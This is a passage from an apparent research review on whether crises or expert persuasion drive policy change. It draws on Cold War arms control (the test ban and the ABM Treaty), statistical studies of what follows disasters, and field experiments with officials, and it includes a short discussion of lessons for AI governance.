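This is close to what the crisis-and-proposal account predicts. The idea existed, officials on both sides knew about it, and the crisis made them separate it from a package that had no chance of being agreed. Like the duty to report reactor accidents, it required little of governments, and neither side had to give up a weapon.

### A test ban that had failed two months earlier

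The campaign to stop nuclear testing began with a different shock, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. But governments had no agreed way to detect cheating on a ban, and years of argument followed.

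At the Conference of Experts in Geneva in July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries studied whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. They concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Formal negotiations opened that October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years. No crisis had just occurred, so the pause was a success, though temporary, for persuasion and for public protest about fallout.

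Experts had done much to make the negotiations possible, but their scientific agreement did not last. Doubts raised by other experts became the main obstacle. New data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the conference had assumed. In 1959 a physicist at RAND calculated that a country could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The Americans therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, which Soviet officials regarded as spying.

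In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere, which would need no inspectors because other countries could detect violations from a distance. Khrushchev refused. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two complete draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other allowed underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both, and seven weeks later Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba.

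After the crisis, both leaders first tried for the complete ban. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and a few sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on Soviet soil. American and Soviet participants had proposed the detectors in London that September at one of the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. The Americans wanted eight to ten inspections and later came down to seven. Khrushchev complained that an American negotiator had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough, but the negotiator denied it. Informal contacts could help, but they could also leave each side with a different idea of what the other had promised.

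In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped the demand for a complete ban. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days, working largely from the Western draft of the previous August. The similarity between the texts is good evidence that preparation mattered, but the draft's earlier rejection shows that having it ready was not enough. The crisis probably made Khrushchev more willing to sign, but he had other reasons. His quarrel with China was becoming an open break that month, and both superpowers had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping.

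Soviet scientists may also have prepared Khrushchev for the compromise. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later recalled urging the minister in charge of nuclear weapons in 1962 to revive the idea of a partial ban. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that contacts between scientists and peace activists in the two blocs influenced Soviet policy, contrary to the common view that their effect was negligible. A review of the book in *Physics Today* praises its detailed account of how Khrushchev's position on the test ban developed, and notes that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs".

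The scientists most wanted a complete test ban, but the crisis did not lead to one. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

### Eight years of argument about missile defence

The case against missile defence is less obvious than the case against testing, since a defence seems to threaten nobody. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 200. Against a full attack the defence is almost useless, because 800 missiles get through. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's missiles on the ground, it can stop all 200 that remain. The other country cannot be sure its rival will never try this. It will probably build more missiles, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire them before it loses them.

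American scientists put the argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964, through Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of it. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*, they said that ABM systems would not stop a determined opponent and would set off a race between defence and offence. They proposed a treaty to limit such systems. Von Hippel, who took part in similar exchanges in the 1980s, credits two senior Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

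The American government needed persuading too. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed a large anti-ballistic missile system, but the military chiefs and many members of Congress wanted one. In January 1967 he brought the past and present White House science advisers and heads of Pentagon research to see President Lyndon Johnson. All of them advised against building a system to defend the country from a Soviet missile attack.

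That June, Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained why defences would drive both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin rejected the argument and, as McNamara remembered it, replied angrily that defence was moral and offence was immoral. Three years after the first conversations between scientists, the argument had either not reached one of the most senior Soviet leaders or not convinced him.

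McNamara's own government then partly adopted Kosygin's position. In September McNamara gave a speech against missile defence and ended it by announcing a small system, supposedly to protect the country from China. Johnson expected the Republicans to attack him in the next year's election for leaving the country undefended. The unanimous advice of his scientists had limited the system but not prevented it.

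Soviet policy began to change over the following year. In July 1967 Sakharov wrote to the leadership to support an American proposal for both countries to hold back on missile defence, without immediate success. By the summer of 1968 the Soviet government had agreed to talks on offensive and defensive missiles. Johnson postponed them because of the invasion of Czechoslovakia that August, so in this case a shock delayed an agreement. Talks opened in November 1969. The treaty that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two ABM sites with 100 interceptors at each, far too few to stop a full attack.

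No focusing event explains that date, and several documents suggest that persuasion had worked. The treaty's preamble presents limits on missile defence as a way to slow the offensive arms race and reduce the risk of nuclear war. American scientists made this argument in 1964, and Kosygin rejected it in 1967.

A Soviet draft report from September 1972, which Evangelista quotes from Millionshchikov's papers, goes further and credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov thought the meetings mattered because the participants knew the subject well and could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with it. He had taken part himself and was reporting to his own academy, so he had good reason to present the results favorably.

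Soviet scientists gave a similar account in 1983, after President Ronald Reagan revived the idea of a national missile defence. Von Hippel (2013) describes a letter in which they recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and counterproductive, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. They wanted American scientists to oppose Reagan's plan, so their account may have been partly flattery. But Millionshchikov had made much the same claim about the treaty eleven years earlier, in a report meant for Soviet readers.

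### Cost, technology and parity

A government might have given up missile defence even if no foreign physicists had argued against it. Interceptors and radars were expensive, and an attacker could defeat them with cheap decoys or extra warheads. The Soviet Union was learning this from the system it had started to build around Moscow. Evangelista also lists the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War among the reasons for restraint, especially on the Soviet side. Khrushchev joked in 1960 that missiles "are not cucumbers", since nobody could eat them and a country needed only so many.

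Cost and technical problems explain why a country would build a small defensive system or none, but they explain less well why it would want a treaty or worry that its defences would provoke the other side. The physicists' argument was itself partly about technical limits, so evidence that the technology was poor does not count against their influence.

The balance of forces is a more serious rival explanation. In 1967 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a treaty might have fixed it in second place. By the early 1970s it had caught up in numbers. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, supports this explanation. The plan was detailed, drew on a report that scientists had helped to write, had expert support and came less than a year after Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance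 Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites work concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The cited work also argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

Domestic opposition also pushed the United States towards a treaty. People who lived near the planned ABM sites protested, scientists testified against the system, and in August 1969 the Senate approved Nixon's version only because the vice-president broke a tie. Nixon's supporters, however, thought the Soviet Union negotiated because it feared American technology and wanted to stop a system that Congress had just agreed to fund.

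The negotiations give this view some support. For a time Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. Soviet leaders also went on building large, accurate missiles that could threaten a first strike, which should have worried them if they had accepted the whole American theory. The United States did not follow the theory consistently either. It had justified putting several warheads on each missile partly as an answer to Soviet defences, but it went on deploying these missiles after the treaty had removed most of that justification.

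Parity and cost therefore seem to explain much of the timing. Persuasion better explains why the two governments chose to limit defences, an idea Kosygin had thought absurd in 1967. Adler makes a strong case that the idea came from the American experts, but a weaker one that Soviet leaders believed it for the experts' reasons.

### Access and a leader willing to listen

In *Ideas do not float freely*, Risse-Kappen argues that foreign experts can influence a government only if they have a channel into its political system and domestic partners who can build a winning coalition. He tested this on "common security", the idea that neither bloc could become safer by making the other less safe. Western arms control experts and European social democrats promoted it in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

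Soviet policy changed less than four years after an international commission published the idea in 1982, while West Germany took about ten years and the idea never became as important in Washington. Risse-Kappen attributes these differences largely to how each country made decisions. Power in the Soviet Union was so centralised that outsiders had almost no influence until Mikhail Gorbachev came to office in 1985, and then they succeeded quickly. In the United States, experts could easily find someone in Congress or the administration to listen, but they struggled to hold a coalition together.

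His judgment that earlier exchanges had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy is hard to reconcile with the ABM Treaty. But he may have been writing mainly about analysts at Soviet policy institutes, whereas Artsimovich and Millionshchikov were eminent physicists. Evangelista thinks Soviet scientists had privileged access to their country's leaders because they were respected, while American scientists had to compete with other groups.

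Experts' influence was fragile when it depended on a few leaders. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* finds that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, its members were freer to promote their views but less effective. Like Eisenhower's scientists, who lost influence under later presidents, they had relied on access to top leaders that political change could end.

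### How far the comparison with AI goes

Researchers have applied this history to AI since at least the 2010s. In a 2019 article on military AI that built partly on Adler's work, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that organised expert communities can bring about arms control and that shared norms could slow the spread of dangerous systems. He also warned that complex military systems will keep having accidents, and that a promise to keep humans in control offers little protection.

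Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. The two technologies differ greatly. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and there is no agreement on its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Critics often object that the technologies are too different to compare. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence and stability, show which approaches are likely to fail, or make an ambitious proposal seem worth discussing.

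That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI expert community could repeat the arms controllers' success. The ABM case depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Soviet physicists could check the claim about decoys for themselves, and satellites could later count the radars and launchers that the treaty limited. Hatz finds that verification is a dominant worry in the AI literature, because software is easy to copy and hard to inspect. Some researchers think governments could manage this by monitoring the advanced chips AI developers need. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that anyone can use a trained model once its developer releases it.

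Rivals may also find it harder to talk about AI safety. Hatz cites research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks giving away sensitive information. The American scientists of 1964 could make their case with general physics, but an AI researcher who wants to convince a foreign colleague that a safety method works may also have to reveal how the model works.

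McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, sees a strong parallel between the nuclear and AI expert communities but notes that the AI community is closer to commercial interests. Many nuclear scientists worked on government programmes, while many AI experts work for companies with a great deal of money at stake. McNamara thinks this could compromise some AI experts and distort the debate. Nuclear experts had interests too, including careers and laboratories that depended on defence budgets. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it still gives officials a reason to discount what AI experts tell them.

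Evangelista is cautious about applying the Soviet experience to China, even on nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, which made restraint attractive. China's economy, however, has been growing relative to America's. Contacts between American and Soviet scientists were also rare enough to be valuable to both governments. Americans and Chinese have many more ways to talk, so a meeting of scientists is less special. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could act on scientific advice if the security establishment objected.

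## Statistical comparisons of what follows disasters

Sputnik, the ozone hole and Chernobyl are famous partly because governments acted afterwards, so they are a poor guide to how often disasters lead to reform, or to whether having a proposal ready helps.

A historian who studies only the disasters that led to major laws cannot tell whether having a draft ready made a difference. Suppose that 200 disasters strike a country over several decades and ten of them lead to major laws. Suppose also that experts had a draft ready for eight of those ten, and for 152 of the 190 disasters that led to no major law. Then 8 of the 160 disasters with a draft led to a law, as did 2 of the 40 without one. Both rates are 5%, so having a draft made no difference, even though experts had one ready for eight of the ten laws.

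Some researchers have tried to avoid this selection problem by collecting every disaster of a given kind, whatever followed it. But they then need a response they can measure the same way each time, such as testimony, a score or a number of bills. None of these is quite the same as a government adopting what experts had proposed.

### Who testifies after a disaster

Thomas Birkland, who gave focusing events their narrow definition, made an early statistical comparison of what follows disasters in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). He coded witnesses' testimony to congressional committees on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power, recording its topics and scoring its tone from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. This let him see whether a disaster changed what Congress debated as well as how much it debated.

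The most important contrast here is between earthquakes and hurricanes, which both kill people and destroy property. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers, who used the hearings to press for measures that would reduce the damage from the next one. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the testimony stayed on disaster relief. Both explanations of expert influence would predict this difference. Where nobody had organised to argue for anything else, Congress discussed sending money, which it already knew how to do.

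Newspaper coverage of hurricanes and earthquakes differed in a similar way. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland sorted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002 by subject. Of 345 earthquake stories, 210 were not tied to a particular earthquake, compared with only 13 of 376 hurricane stories that were not tied to a particular hurricane. Earthquake risk stayed in the news between disasters, for example in stories about where to build nuclear plants. The table covers only the stories tied to an actual event.

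| Subject | Hurricane stories (363) | Earthquake stories (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 28% | 29% |
| Relief | 14% | 17% |
| Reducing future damage | 4% | 16% |
| Science | 4% | 19% |

Recovery and relief got about the same share of attention after both kinds of disaster, but stories about an earthquake were four times as likely to discuss how to limit the damage from the next one. Reporters were probably calling the same seismologists and engineers who testified in Congress, though the counts do not record whom they called.

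Other differences between the two hazards could explain the pattern. Forecasters can track a hurricane for days, so much of the useful advice concerns the approaching storm. Nobody can predict an earthquake in this way, so stronger buildings are the main defence. The expert community may have grown up around earthquakes because engineers' remedies suit them. Committees also choose their witnesses, so a long list of seismologists may mean that Congress had already decided to listen to them.

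Testimony measures attention but not adoption, so the laws have to be checked separately. In 1977 Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act, which funded research on predicting earthquakes and limiting their damage. Birkland links the act to concerns raised by the earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and San Fernando, California, in 1971. It passed six years after the San Fernando earthquake, which is too slow for the usual picture of a policy window that closes within months. The delay fits better with an expert community that kept using the two disasters as evidence long after the public had lost interest.

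In 2004, 27 years after setting up the earthquake programme, Congress created a programme to reduce the damage from hurricanes and other windstorms. It was modelled on the earthquake programme and passed as part of the law that renewed it. People working on one hazard borrowed a design already in use for another, much as the American nuclear operators' institute served as a model for an international one.

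The earthquake experts had an easier time getting a law passed than changing behaviour. Birkland found that states other than California did little planning for earthquakes, and their building codes usually took no account of them. Between 1988 and mid-1996, spending from the main federal fund for reducing damage from natural hazards was less than 2% of spending on disaster relief. States could draw on this fund only after a disaster, although the experts had argued for acting beforehand. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress enlarged the fund and helped people sell homes in flood-prone areas, but still required a disaster to come first. It did not create an explicit programme for acting before disasters until 2000, and then gave it little money.

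Project Impact shows how weak support was outside the profession. The federal disaster agency started the programme in 1997 to help towns prepare for disasters. Its supporters credited it with limiting damage in Seattle from an earthquake in early 2001, but the Bush administration ended it that year, and few local politicians objected. Birkland concludes that the professionals who deal with disasters had become interested in reducing damage, but few others had.

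### An oil spill law that waited fourteen years

Oil spills, another of Birkland's four subjects, show how long a bill can stall before a disaster helps it pass. For fourteen years Congress failed to pass a comprehensive bill on who should pay for oil spills, partly because the House and Senate disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in the summer of 1990. The act made polluters liable for more of the damage, let states keep their stricter rules and required new tankers to have double hulls.

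This is one of the clearest examples of a bill that needed a disaster to pass. Legislators knew the problem and had most of the text, and there is no sign that they were gradually reaching agreement before the tanker hit the reef. But in December 1976 another tanker, the *Argo Merchant*, had broken up off Massachusetts and spilled more than 7 million gallons of oil while Congress was considering the same kind of law. The wind carried most of that oil out to sea, and the bills kept failing. The selection problem matters here because anyone who looked only at 1989 would conclude that a big spill and a pending bill are enough to produce a law.

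The case is better evidence about prepared proposals than about expert communities. The dispute was mainly over money and the powers of the states, which legislators, oil companies and shipowners understood well enough without scientific advice. Birkland's study of testimony cannot show how much the spill itself contributed, because it records what witnesses said and not why members of Congress changed their votes.

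### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested in 85 countries whether those that suffer more disasters than usual go on to improve their policies more than others. They call this idea the "disaster-reform hypothesis".

Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy using the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 United Nations agreement on reducing the risk from natural hazards. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as setting up early warning systems. The researchers averaged each country's scores for 2007–2011 and again for 2011–2015, and treated the difference as policy change.

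The researchers used an international database of 10,976 disasters from 1970 to 2011. They chose this long period so they could compare each country with its own past, since a storm that kills 20 people may be routine in one country and a national shock in another. For each country, they divided the average for 2007–2011 by the long-term average, separately for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. A score of 2 for deaths, for example, means twice the usual number.

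Nearly three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those hit harder than usual did not report more progress than the others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. It stayed that way when the researchers changed the baseline from 10 to 40 years, and when they allowed for national income, type of hazard and each country's starting score.

The averages do not show how much countries differed. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had suffered economic losses of about 5.5 and 3.4 times their respective long-term averages. Chile's score then rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study. Japan's did not change, even though its losses included those from the earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident. The largest increase, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

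These results are strong evidence against the idea that disasters bring reform by themselves. They are weaker evidence against the crisis-and-proposal account, which predicts reform only where a proposal is ready, because nobody measured whether one was. Suppose one country in ten had a good proposal waiting, and a severe disaster raised the score by half a point in those countries and nowhere else. The average for the countries hit by severe disasters would rise by only 0.05. Changes in score varied widely between countries, with a standard deviation of around 0.45 in most income groups, so a comparison between two halves of the sample would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, too large to detect an effect of 0.05.

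On the other hand, these governments already had ideas to draw on, because the Hyogo Framework had given them all the same list of 22 measures two years before the study began. The result suggests that readiness requires more than a good document, since otherwise a bad run of disasters should have led governments to act on the list. A United Nations list may be too general to count as a prepared proposal, or it may need someone at home to press for it.

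Another weakness is that the disasters and the first set of scores come from the same years. If a country was flooded in 2007 and reformed in 2008, the reform would have raised its starting score, and the study would have recorded less improvement afterwards. So the design may miss the quick responses that a policy window is supposed to produce. Governments also scored themselves. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores for Swaziland and Chile against the scientific literature, and argue that governments had little reason to cheat because no money depended on the answers. But officials can disagree about what deserves a 3 or a 4, and most of the changes were smaller than half a point.

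The database also includes far more than focusing events. A disaster is included if it kills ten people or affects a hundred, or if the government declares an emergency or asks for foreign help. Even droughts and epidemics, which build up slowly, qualify. A study of this kind can show that a few bad years do not usually lead to better policy, but not what happens after the rare disaster that dominates national politics for a month.

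### What 549 cities did

Some of the same researchers then looked at cities, where voters can reach officials more easily. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. For each city, the researchers counted the disasters that had struck the surrounding region in the previous five years.

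They also checked whether each measure dealt with a kind of disaster that had recently struck the region, which the study of countries had not done. Just under half did (flood defences after a flood, for example). Another 17% prepared for hazards the region had not recently faced, 16% improved emergency planning in general, and the rest had little to do with disasters.

Overall, disasters made only a modest difference to what cities did. Cities generally did not do more when more people were killed or affected. Where politics was stable and officials were hired on merit, larger economic losses were associated with more measures against the same kind of disaster. Where stability or merit-based hiring was low, losses had no significant effect. This supports the idea that a shock changes policy only where certain conditions already exist, but the condition that matters may simply be wealth.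 Of the 229 cities in the most stable countries, 227 were in high-income ones. Rich countries have more expensive property to lose and more staff to plan with, so wealth could explain both the high losses and the response.

Cities also took more measures after recent disasters than after older ones, which fits Kingdon's view that opportunities for policy change fade. In regions with more disasters, cities took fewer measures against hazards they had not just experienced. A group that wants officials to prepare for something unprecedented may therefore gain little from a disaster of a different kind, and might even have less success while officials deal with the familiar one.

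The city data do not show when a city first adopted each measure, so some flood defences may have been under way before the flood. Cities volunteered the information, and most were in richer countries. A city that did nothing after a disaster may not have submitted a report, so part of the selection problem remains.

Counting measures doesn't show whether they did any good. In *Assessing the myth of disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mondino and colleagues (2024) instead examined whether floods became less deadly after a catastrophic one in 23 of the countries most prone to floods. PreventionWeb, under the same title, describes a catastrophic flood as one whose death toll exceeded the country's historical average. After allowing for the size and type of flood, they found that death rates rarely fell. This suggests that the safety gains people expect after a terrible flood are uncommon.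 It doesn't prove that policy stood still, since a government could have passed a good law and then failed to enforce it.

None of the three studies recorded what experts had proposed before each disaster. Uppsala University's *Data repository* has the data and code for all three, so someone could add that information. This would be slow, because they would have to search each country's reports and draft laws from the years before the disaster, including unused drafts.

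### Mass shootings and the party in power

American gun laws allow a cleaner test of the effects of a shock. The fifty states pass their own gun laws, and mass shootings occur in some states and not others in a given year, with timing that is close to random. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares how gun legislation changed in states that had just had a shooting with how it changed elsewhere in the same period. If, for example, gun bills rise by 5% across the country but by 20% in the states with shootings, the extra 15 percentage points are probably due to the shootings.

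Their records covered 1989 to 2014 and included 169 mass shootings, 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws. They counted a shooting if it killed at least four people besides the gunman, was not connected with gangs or other crime, and was not mainly a killing within a family. They paid people who did not know the study's purpose to read summaries of the laws and judge whether each tightened or loosened gun control.

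A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Shootings with more deaths or more television coverage led to more bills. They caused only 0.13% of gun deaths, but on a rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. Shocks can put a subject on the agenda even when the underlying problem has not changed.

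The laws passed after a shooting depended on which party controlled the state legislature. In Republican-controlled states, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in Democratic-controlled states, and no significant overall increase in laws tightening restrictions. Republican legislators drew a different lesson from massacres than many people outside the party, who would expect them to lead to stricter laws. After a shooting at a Texas high school, for example, the state expanded a scheme to train and arm school staff, and one of its Republican supporters argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns".

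So a shock gave legislators a reason to act on the remedy they already preferred, whatever it was. A crisis may therefore help an expert community's opponents at least as much as the community itself, if those opponents hold power and have their own answer. Eisenhower similarly chose between two camps of scientists after Sputnik.

Democrats generally wanted stricter gun laws but did not pass significantly more of them, so party preference does not explain everything. Weaker organisation may be one reason. Luca and colleagues cite earlier research which found that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main lobby for gun owners, and that supporters of gun rights were more likely to write letters and give money. Christopher Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected this to change, because gun-control campaigners had become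 better organised and would now be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue made news. If he is right, a repeat of the study with later shootings should find more laws tightening restrictions in Democratic states. That would help test whether preparation matters, although better-organised groups would also lobby more between shootings, so persuasion could also explain the result.

The design gives much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between countries. When Luca and colleagues assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, they found no effect, as they should have. Removing any one state from the data barely changed the results. But the findings about whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions are less secure than those about the number of bills. The two readers assigned to each law disagreed almost half the time, and after dropping those laws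 and the neutral or unclear ones, Luca and colleagues were left with 37% of the total. The estimates for stricter laws are imprecise, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to significantly more laws tightening restrictions, under both parties, but this finding is based on only 11 cases.

The method also cannot detect a national response. If every state had reacted equally to the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, comparing states would have shown no effect. Gun control is an unusual subject for a study of experts, since nearly every American politician had a position on it before the shooting. Parties may have no settled positions for a shock to reinforce when the subject is a new technology that few politicians have thought about.

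### Thirteen Swiss floods

*Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024), a study of Swiss floods, comes closer than any of these to measuring readiness. Glaus and colleagues identified 13 major floods between 1848 and 2020 and asked which led to a fundamental change in policy. They used historical accounts to find out whether a coalition or a federal agency was already pressing for the change when each flood struck.

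They credit only three floods with such a change. After the 1868 flood, the national government took over responsibility for flood defences from the cantons and villages, and built a system based on river engineering and forestry. The 1987 flood led to a 1991 law that put land-use planning ahead of engineering. The 2005 flood strengthened a newer approach, which combined defences with warnings, emergency planning and environmental protection.

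In each case, people had already been arguing for the new policy. The Swiss Forestry Association had warned for years that cutting down forests made floods worse, but officials ignored it until 1868. Environmental groups had spent decades before 1987 asking for rivers to have more room. By 2005 the advocates were in four federal agencies. Press and parliamentary attention, by contrast, was unusually high only after the 2005 flood. Glaus and colleagues conclude that a damaging flood is necessary but not sufficient for policy change, and that people must already be arguing for the change before the flood.

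Their own figures allow a simpler explanation. These are the six most expensive floods, with damage adjusted to recent values.

| Flood | Damage (million Swiss francs) | Cantons affected | Fundamental change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2,800 | 16 | Yes |
| 1868 | 1,436 | 5 | Yes |
| 1987 | 1,270 | 5 | Yes |
| 1978 | 930 | 13 | No |
| 1876 | 826 | 13 | No |
| 1993 | 735 | 2 | No |

The three floods that changed policy were also the three most expensive. Cost alone correctly sorts all 13 cases, so the comparison is not evidence that organised advocates made any difference. The argument that they did rests on historical detail, and the flood of 1978 is hard to fit into it. By then environmental groups were active, and experts and officials had begun to design flood policy around land use, yet the planning law of 1979 left out the flood-risk zones that had seemed necessary after the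 disaster. Perhaps the coalition was not yet strong enough. But a researcher who already knows that policy changed in 1991 and not in 1979 can easily describe the advocates as ready only in the later year.

The timing also casts doubt on the claim that the 2005 flood brought in Switzerland's new approach. The government had set up a national platform on natural hazards in 1997, and its agencies had made the approach official guidance in 2001, four years before the flood. Glaus and colleagues do not credit the floods of 1993, 1999 and 2000 with these changes, because officials had already decided to give rivers more space. The 2005 flood probably brought more money and faster work on warning systems, but agencies that had already been persuaded seem to have made the main choice themselves.

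Switzerland also went without a major flood between 1910 and 1978. In those years it added articles on water protection, spatial planning, the environment and water management to its constitution, and the 1991 policy grew partly out of them. A study that looked only at what followed disasters would have missed all four articles.

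## Field experiments on persuading officials

Swiss flood agencies adopted a new approach four years before the flood that supposedly prompted it, but the records do not show what persuaded them. An experimenter can test persuasion more directly by giving expert information to randomly chosen officials and not to others. If the two groups later behave differently, the information is probably the reason.

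Field experiments on persuading officials measure different things, so it is easy to read too much into their results. An official can open a message without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. A mayor who adopts a cheap measure after a briefing might still refuse to fight for an expensive law.

### Emails about AI to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment they ran in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers recorded who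 clicked the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised this kind of engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Legislators responded more in states that had not yet passed any AI law, which suggests that outsiders can get legislators' attention more easily early on. They also responded more in legislatures with plenty of staff, although legislatures with fewer staff probably needed the help more.

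Nobody measured whether the emails changed legislators' minds, and in some offices an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports another email experiment, in which local economic data made Democratic legislators more likely to open a message but had no effect on Republicans.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

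*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports separate experiments on officials' beliefs and on policy adoption. In the first, 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, saw the result of a study from another country, and estimated again. On average, they moved about a third of the way from their first estimate towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change their estimate at all. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, and responded about as much to bad news as to good news.

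Other researchers have found officials harder to persuade. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports that officials and development staff responded more to good news than to bad, and paid little attention to how uncertain a result was. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* cites several studies in which policymakers resisted changing their beliefs and looked for reasons to keep their original choice. The Brazilian officials may have been more open because few of them had a record to defend on the programme.

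The second experiment took place at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers, and did not invite another 937. The presenter explained what the letters looked like and how much they had raised tax payments in earlier trials. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned each municipality and asked whether it sent reminders.

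About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group did. Attending the session raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. To estimate this, the researchers took the difference between everyone they had invited and everyone they had not, about 4 points, and divided it by the share of those invited who attended. Comparing mayors who came with mayors who stayed away would have been misleading, because keener mayors were more likely to come. The true effect of attending could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 20 points.

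The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. Officials in the uninvited group misjudged the effect of the letters by about 7 points on average, and a mayor's attendance reduced that error by about 1.4 points. Municipal tax staff's estimates also improved, even though the invitations had gone to mayors, so the information seems to have spread within the town hall.

This is the best evidence that experts can change policy through persuasion alone, with no crisis. But the measure Hjort and colleagues chose was cheap, easy and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can adopt it without anyone else's approval. The mayors also had reason to trust the session, because their national association hosted it. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

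### Why cities dropped measures that worked

American cities often failed to keep measures they had tested themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on small changes to their letters and emails. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid. In 52 of the trials, though, the city had not sent a similar message before. City staff had helped design the trials and had already cleared any political objections, but when DellaVigna and colleagues contacted the departments from 2021, only 27% of the trials had led to lasting use of the new message.

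| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message / message was new | 67% / 12% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| Original staff member still there / gone | 33% / 19% |
| Larger cities / smaller cities | 32% / 22% |
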